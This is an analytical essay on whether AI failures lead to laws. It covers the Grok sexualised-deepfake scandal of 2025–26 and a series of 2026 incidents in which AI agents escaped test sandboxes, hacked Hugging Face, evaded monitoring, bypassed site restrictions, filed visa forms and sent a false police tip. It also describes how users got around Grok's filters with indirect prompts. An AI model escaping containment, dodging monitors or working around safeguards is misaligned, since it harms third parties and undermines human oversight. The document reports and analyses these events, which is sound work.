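Most failures never come close to producing a law. No law followed Microsoft's racist chatbot Tay, Facebook's mistranslated "good morning" or Bard's telescope error, probably for different reasons. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, which left little for legislators to fix, and a factual error about astronomy mainly harms the company that makes it.

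Some failures have an effect only after the government changes. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid buying AI models with what the order called ideological biases. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, a clear reference to the images that Google's Gemini had produced 17 months earlier. The Biden administration had shown no interest in such an order. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and a possible solution had existed since early 2024, but politicians with a motive to act came to power only in 2025.

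Other laws began without any particular failure. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission. The Commission published its plans in February 2020 and proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed the text more than any other event. The European Parliament then pushed for duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. A failure did prompt a later addition, the ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people.

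California's legislators were also planning ahead when they passed the state's first law on driverless cars in 2012. Such cars were then rare experiments, and the law was meant to let companies test them on public roads. The state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, is mainly about catastrophes that have not happened.

### Why histories of successful laws exaggerate the effect

Anyone who starts with a famous law and looks backwards will nearly always find a failure that preceded it. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an average of about 70 incidents a month since 2016. Dozens of failures therefore occurred in the month before any AI law passed in those years, and at least one of them probably involved a system like those the law covers.

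Suppose researchers follow 20 states for ten years, or 200 state-years. A notorious AI failure happens in 150 of those state-years, and legislators pass an AI law in 15 of the 150. In the 50 state-years without such a failure, they pass five laws. The chance of a law is 10% with or without a failure, so the failures make no difference. A historian who studies only the 20 laws will find that 75% of them followed a failure and might wrongly conclude that failures drive legislation.

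If legislators had passed only two laws in the 50 quiet years, the chance of a law would be 4% without a failure and 10% with one, so failures could have a large effect. But there would still be no law in 135 of the 150 state-years with a failure. The historian would see only the other 15 and would greatly overestimate the chance that the next scandal leads to a law.

Politicians add to this bias, because the sponsor of a bill has an incentive to cite a recent tragedy even if the bill predates it. Birkland writes that an event gives advocates "the rhetorical devices they need" to make their arguments more effective. If those arguments win votes, the event did matter, but we can't tell from a speech that mentions a death whether the bill already had those votes. The 28–5 vote on SB 243 is more informative because it shows how much support the bill had before the Raine lawsuit.

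The evidence also has to include bills that did not become law, such as AB 1064 and the Senate's bill on driverless cars, which were each linked to a shocking event. A fair test would take every AI bill introduced in a set of states, record whether a related failure became public while the bill was pending, and compare the share that became law in each group. Researchers would also have to account for how long each bill was pending, since a failure is more likely to occur over a longer period.

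## What did the Grok image scandal change?

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images led xAI to restrict its chatbot within weeks and the EU to ban a type of app within a year, but there is no sign that the company lost users or investors because of it. The scandal began in late December 2025, when people on the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned both X and Grok. Many of the victims were bystanders, so Karpoff and Lott's findings would suggest that the company had less to fear from its customers than from courts and officials.

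### How many images Grok produced

Musk announced on December 24 that X users could edit pictures with Grok. They did not need permission from whoever posted them, according to Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026). Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the two best estimates of what followed. One is by its authors, for the *New York Times*, and the other is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023.

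| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| All images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

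Both teams used AI to classify the images, and the newspaper's reporters also checked some by hand. The gap between the totals is too large to be due to chance, because an estimate from a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images. The difference must come mainly from what each team counted and how strictly its software classified images. A separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on January 5 and 6, or roughly 160,000 a day, which is close to the newspaper's average of 200,000.

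The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. The Center found 101 in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the margin of error runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the software classified every age correctly. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of Grok's images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's share. But this count included people who looked 18 and images that were not sexualised.

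Neither of the large estimates measured consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not try to. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. If half of the lower estimate of 1.8 million images showed real women who had not agreed, that would be 900,000 images. By comparison, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

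### What xAI restricted

Musk's first public reaction, on January 2, was a laughing emoji. The next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but the tool kept working as before.

X's first restriction, on January 8 (January 9 in Harrison Dupré's timeline), limited image editing to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still digitally undress people, and Grok's website still allowed it for free.

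On January 14, X stopped the public Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X also blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If X had been worried mainly about its reputation rather than the law, it would have had no reason to leave the feature on anywhere.

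Outsiders could check the restrictions, and they found that the restrictions mostly worked on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also reported that the flood of such images on Grok's public account had stopped.

Grok's separate app and website still produced sexualised images after the January announcement. Nine Reuters reporters asked the chatbot to alter photographs, sometimes telling it that the people in them were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In the first round, in mid-January, it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests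 despite new restrictions*. The reporters were looking for weaknesses, so this rate doesn't show how often ordinary users succeeded. But they had told Grok outright that the subjects did not consent, which should have made refusing easy.

Five months later, the magazine *WIRED* found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women still on Grok's website. The women included the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and some of the images looked like real photographs. Users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI had removed the links *WIRED* found. This was far fewer than the millions in January, but *WIRED* could see only what users had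 made public.

In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The lawsuit may deter other users, but it does not make Grok safer. xAI also reports suspected child abuse images to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center has said that more than 90% of these reports lack the information it needs to act, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

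### Whether more people used X

Musk praised a jump in X's user growth during the scandal. On January 6, the company's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history.

Independent data show that use of Grok's image tool on X rose about fourteenfold, but not how many people joined X or returned to it. Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

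Other news could also explain much of the traffic. On January 3, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and people tend to turn to X for such news. Bier did not mention Grok's images. A better test would compare an outside firm's estimates of daily users for X and for a rival such as Threads.

Still, use of the tool rose fourteenfold, whereas a company would fear that a failure would reduce use. Some users wanted the images that outraged other people, so the company had a commercial reason to keep the feature. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that limiting the feature to subscribers simply made the images profitable.

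### Why xAI's valuations are a poor test

On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. Press reports put its valuation at about $230 billion. Newspapers had already reported talks at that valuation in November 2025, so the investors had probably settled the price before the scandal began, and some may have been unable to withdraw. The fundraising therefore doesn't prove that investors did not care about the scandal. *The Atlantic* asked many of X's investors whether they endorsed the use of Grok for such images, and none replied.

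SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, valuing xAI at $250 billion and itself at $1 trillion. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had to judge what the scandal might cost. SpaceX also paid in its own shares, so only the ratio between the two valuations mattered. Doubling both would have given xAI's shareholders the same fifth of the combined company.

In May, ahead of its June stock market listing, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them over Grok. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Grok. Even the whole sum is only 0.03% of the $1.96 trillion at which SpaceX began trading. But the $530 million covers only the losses the company considered likely enough to record, so the final cost could be much higher.

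### Investigations and blocks

Officials reacted within days, mostly by using powers they already had.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | India | The IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report what it has done |
| January 2 | France | Prosecutors promise to investigate |
| January 3 | Malaysia | The communications regulator announces an investigation |
| January 10 | Indonesia | The government blocks Grok |
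| January 11 | Malaysia | The government blocks Grok |
| January 12 | Britain | The media regulator Ofcom opens an investigation |
| January 14 | California | The attorney general opens an investigation |
| January 26 | European Union | The Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| February | Britain and Ireland | The data protection regulators open investigations |

Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about a month, but the blocks may have had more influence than their length suggests. X announced its strictest rules three days after the second block began. That was also two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and the same day California opened one, so it is impossible to say which government influenced X most.

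French prosecutors added the images to an existing case against X, which they had opened in January 2025 over its algorithms. Data protection regulators used an existing law in an unusual way. As Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains, they treated a fake nude of a real person as possibly unlawful processing of that person's data, and not only as offensive content that X should remove. This allowed them to ask whether xAI had built in safeguards from the start. In preliminary findings in June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI might have broken federal law by failing to do so. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

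The American federal government did much less. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but most of the pressure came from the states. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI in January (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). Their demands included letting every X user decide whether Grok may edit their pictures, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

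### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The scandal's clearest effect on legislation was an EU ban on nudification apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The EU passed it quickly because a suitable bill was already under discussion. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included changes to the AI Act. The proposal contained no such ban, but in March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added one to their versions.

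The amendment came into force on July 27 (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That was 334 days after the first investigations, about 100 days less than California's companion chatbot law took.

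The package passed quickly in large part because its main purpose was to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, so legislators had to finish before then, and they did so with six days to spare. A separate bill on nudification apps would have had no such deadline.

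The duties for most of these systems will now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will start on August 2, 2028, a year late. The same law added a clause that gave people faster protection against fake nudes, a visible harm, while delaying protection against less visible harms such as unfair hiring software. The scandal did not cause the delay, because the Commission had proposed it six weeks before the scandal began.

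### The lawsuits by Oregon and Virginia

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI) on November 23, 2026, almost eleven months after the images first spread. Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026) calls these the first lawsuits by states against SpaceX. Baltimore had filed a similar lawsuit in March (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

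The states relied on consumer protection laws, which mainly protect customers, but many of the victims had never used Grok. The states therefore accused the companies of deceiving X's users about its safeguards. For example, X announced in January that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, but users could still make such images in the separate app (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). The states also allege that Grok can still produce nonconsensual images and even gives users instructions for getting around its limits (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026).

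Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalty would be $57.5 million if the court counted each of the estimated 23,000 images of children, or $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million Virginians with an X account. Even the larger penalty would be only 0.13% of SpaceX's value in June. The states also asked the courts to take away any illegal profits and ban the practices, and a ban could cost the company more than the fines.

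These lawsuits are the first part of the scandal that an event study could examine, because SpaceX's shares had traded for about 110 days by then. The study would probably not detect an effect. With a standard deviation of 1.5% in daily returns, a loss in market value would have to exceed about $58 billion to be statistically significant, far more than either penalty.

The company blamed users, saying that "bad actors" had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened those safeguards. It made the same argument against three private lawsuits, including one by a woman who alleges that someone used Grok to sexualise a photograph from her middle school graduation (Hutchinson's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026)).

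The argument has some force for people who traded elaborate prompts to defeat the filters, but it is much weaker for the flood in January, when a request as simple as "remove her clothes" was often enough. Virginia also cites Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. The case was therefore a failure of the maker's safeguards as well as misuse by customers. The response was also not especially quick. The first restriction came 15 days after Musk announced the editing feature, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within three days of completing the rollout.

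### What would have changed anyway

Governments were already working to address intimate deepfakes before the Grok scandal, so it had little to do with some of the changes in 2026.

| Change in 2026 | Earlier step | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI restricts Grok | None known | Probably not in January |
| EU bans nudification apps | No ban in the November 2025 proposal | Perhaps, but later |
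| EU postpones high-risk duties | Proposed in November 2025 | Almost certainly |
| Britain's offence of creating intimate deepfakes takes effect | Passed in June 2025 | Yes, but perhaps later |
| American platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours | Passed in May 2025 | Yes, on the same day |
| Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX | Existing consumer protection laws | No |

Of the changes that followed the scandal, xAI's own restrictions are the most likely to have been caused by it. The company had marketed a "spicy mode" that set Grok apart from its rivals, and its owner laughed at the first complaints. Without the outcry, xAI would have had little reason to switch off a popular feature two or three weeks after launching it.

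The drafts are good evidence that the scandal led to the EU ban, because the clause was missing in November and present in March. But Britain had announced a plan to ban nudification tools in December 2025, before the scandal, and a 2024 EU directive already required member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes by June 2027. Somebody might well have proposed a European ban within a few years anyway, though it would have needed another bill to amend the AI Act.

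In May 2025, the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them, so that requirement did not yet apply to X in January 2026. It took effect on schedule on May 19, 2026. California could act sooner because it had recently passed a law against fabricated intimate images, which its attorney general cited in a cease-and-desist letter to xAI (California Insider's *California AG Sends Cease-and-Desist Letter to Musk’s xAI Over Nonconsensual Explicit Images*).

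The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make such images, is the best American example of a bill the scandal might have pushed through. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, at the height of the outcry. But the Senate had already passed a version in July 2024, which died in the House. By November 26, House leaders had still not scheduled a vote on the new one, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

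## What changed after AI agents acted without permission in 2026?

AI labs paused parts of their training and spent more on safeguards after their agents broke into or misused other organisations' systems in 2026, but Congress passed no new law. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or filling in online forms. The labs made some of these changes within days of the failures, but they would probably have had to make others anyway as their models became more capable. The only US government action that made a company withdraw a model came in June, before the first big failure.

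### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

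This hacking test became a public AI failure because the models entered another company's servers, where they obtained limited private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, although OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unapproved channel and that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the immediate faults and the tests resumed, because the people in charge did not know what the internal team had seen. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, about eight weeks after the team first noticed the problems and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the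 incident.

The company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't used it on the hacking tests. It later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A similar gap was behind the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025, when none of OpenAI's usual tests covered sycophancy.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

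OpenAI disclosed more incidents in late September. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign of damage.

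There were far more incidents than these. Mills (2026) reported on September 26, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Examples included getting around safeguards, leaving test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

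That figure is a poor guide to the number of public AI failures. It includes unsuccessful attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and most episodes had caused no known harm outside the labs. Mills's sources said that labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour produces large totals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a lab would record 10,000 attempts after about 670,000 such runs.

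Some incidents did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Altman still considered the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic published its own disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal.

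Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and a State Department official said the model had not hacked any system. In July, another Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable".

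Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, when OpenAI was publishing its own. OpenAI's disclosures may have prompted Anthropic to search its records more thoroughly, or Anthropic may already have been planning to. If one lab's failure leads others to check their own models, a study that looks only at the lab that failed will underestimate the failure's effect.

The company responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported. This should prevent the same kind of accident during tests, but it may also make the tests less realistic, since customers' agents use the live internet.

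### What the labs paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model that has already learned to predict text attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause applied only to OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and smaller training runs continued. News reports described OpenAI as having "halted development" twice, which is broader than what the company's own statements describe.

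| Company | What it stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or reach the internet | From late July, restored case by case | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The intrusion and the abilities of a new model, Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 | The same |
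| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | About four weeks from September 25 | A separate incident on September 20 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the end of the September pause on October 23. By then the company had barred internet access when training its most advanced models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and staff use of the models.

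The pauses only partly qualify as substantive responses because outsiders can't easily check them. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI did not say when its summer slowdown began. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved during the intrusion and published their own report, but they did not study the pause.

Anthropic's pause became public only around the start of September, when Nolan (2026) reported it in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. One of the two incidents behind the pause involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. On August 14, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Some of its training may already have been on hold.

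OpenAI's new safeguards have a continuing cost. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion, can use tools. If the monitoring software flags a possible serious breach, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a $10 million run would cost about $2 million more. Few of the promises that labs made after earlier failures came with a cost estimate, though OpenAI is the only source for this one.

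OpenAI announced on August 7 that it would slow the development of GPT-6 Astra, but the model still reached the public soon afterwards. By November 9, Anthropic was comparing its new model with Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Whether the failures caused the pauses

OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer slowdown: the intrusion and the growing abilities of Astra, a model that had played no part in the intrusion. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" capability. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems without step-by-step instructions, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal safety rules first published in 2023, required the company to slow down in that case, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing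 cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency, according to Fortune (2026). That may simply be the more convenient thing to say, but the dates and details in OpenAI's own account make it possible to separate some of the causes:

- **Stopping risky research runs in July.** OpenAI did this immediately after the intrusion, more than two weeks before it announced its concerns about Astra. The intrusion almost certainly caused it.
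- **Monitoring all of Astra's work with tools.** OpenAI added this after August 7 because of Astra's abilities. The framework would probably have led to something similar without the intrusion.
- **The two-week pause in reinforcement learning.** OpenAI attributes this to both, and nothing it has published shows whether either would have been enough.

But the framework is a weak guarantee, because labs can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Without the intrusion, OpenAI might have rated Astra lower or interpreted "slow down" more loosely.

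Political pressure is a less convincing explanation for the summer slowdown. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. Sanders posted it on August 10, after OpenAI had restricted its research runs and three days after it announced the slowdown of Astra, so the threat could have affected only what came later.

OpenAI announced the September pause within hours of disclosing the incidents on government websites, but its incident report attributes the pause to another model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company's kill switch also failed in that incident. OpenAI may therefore have paused because of something the public had not yet heard about, rather than because of the website incidents or the bad publicity.

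It is also unclear how much publicity mattered in July. OpenAI barely reacted to its agents' behaviour in May and early July, when nobody outside the company knew of it, but reacted strongly after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July incident. This suggests that publicity has an effect, but that incident was also far more serious, and managers understood it much better. OpenAI's own monitoring had also flagged it, so the company would probably have restricted its research runs even if Hugging Face had said nothing.

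Karpoff and Lott's work on reputational losses would predict a weak response to this failure, because the agents attacked a third party, Hugging Face, and ChatGPT's users had little reason to leave over it. Yet OpenAI changed how it trains its models more broadly than it had after failures that harmed its own users. One likely reason is that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's network, which gave the company a strong motive to protect its research systems whatever its customers thought.

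The repairs also had a precedent. OpenAI had halted its staff's access to a long-running model that tried to get around security restrictions, then restored limited access with new safeguards, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The summer response was much larger but followed a similar procedure.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was Anthropic's longest announced delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

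The year's incidents may still have influenced Amodei, who had called for slower development in September, after several of them. A series of failures can change an executive's mind even if no single one does. But Amodei also had a reason unrelated to failures, since a more capable model needs better security before a company trains it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each reason mattered.

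The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is presumably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors are still training their own models. So even a lab that stops its largest project in response to danger may do little to slow the field.

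### What the government had already done in June

The federal government began intervening in the release of AI models before the July intrusion. A June executive order created a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require companies to obtain a licence.

On June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the model could find security flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored the models on July 1, after the government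 lifted the controls.

This was the year's strongest federal action against an AI model. It came after Amazon researchers looked for the flaw and reported it, not after a public AI failure. Officials could act quickly because export law already gave them the power, much as California already had the power to suspend Cruise's permits.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amounted to a licensing system in practice. If so, federal control over the most advanced models was already increasing before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. A before-and-after comparison starting on July 16 would miss that trend and overstate the intrusion's effect.

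### Bills in Congress

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the makers of the most powerful models to be able to shut those models down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Companies that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call.

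The bill names the intrusion as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. So the public failure can't have inspired the bill, though it may have encouraged Lieu and Moran to introduce it that week.

The bill's reporting rules also might not have covered the intrusion that its sponsors were citing. Companies would have to report only a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test, so the company could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident.

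The intrusion more clearly influenced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by calling for new language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its permitted environment. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. The sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 similarly changed a pending bill, but that bill soon became law, while the containment language is still a proposal.

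By mid-September, none of the bills had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Bill or proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Require a way to shut models down |
| Safety frameworks | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
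| Federal testing | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Set up a testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Innovation and accountability | John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Not yet public in September |

Each of these bills has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so party loyalty alone does not explain why they stalled. President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Both feared losing America's lead over China. In Kingdon's model of policy windows, legislators had a problem and several possible solutions, but the politicians who controlled the outcome had little motive to act.

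Roll Call attributed the new interest in September to "dire warnings from industry". Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation had also caused public alarm that month. These warnings seem to have added at least as much urgency to the talks as the July intrusion, then two months old. The Thune–Klobuchar bill builds on legislation that the two senators had already taken through a committee in the previous Congress.

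Hawley announced another bill on September 29. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply to agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. That would give labs a financial reason to prevent harm to bystanders such as Hugging Face.

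### The accord, the reporting demand and the auditors

The White House relied on agreements instead of legislation. On September 29, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). The document describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should have. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

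Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning the executives to the White House, so OpenAI's September 25 disclosures can't have caused the meeting. They may have affected what the companies signed. The July intrusion and the executives' own calls for a slowdown are more plausible causes of the meeting.

There is little doubt that Anthropic's disclosure prompted the government's response. On October 9, the day Anthropic told the administration about the incidents, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as the task force's first "action" and wrote that the Anthropic incident had spurred it. The task force's statement also cites the disclosure.

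It is less clear what the demand changed. The task force called reporting "not optional" but named no penalties and no law that would support them (full text in Curi and colleagues). OpenAI had already warned federal agencies about its incidents in September, and Anthropic had contacted the State Department the day before the demand. The companies took longer to discover what their models had done than to report it. A duty to report incidents immediately would not have revealed the false police tip any sooner, because Anthropic took about two months to find it.

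On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The audits could provide a check from outside the company, which the training pauses lacked, but their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

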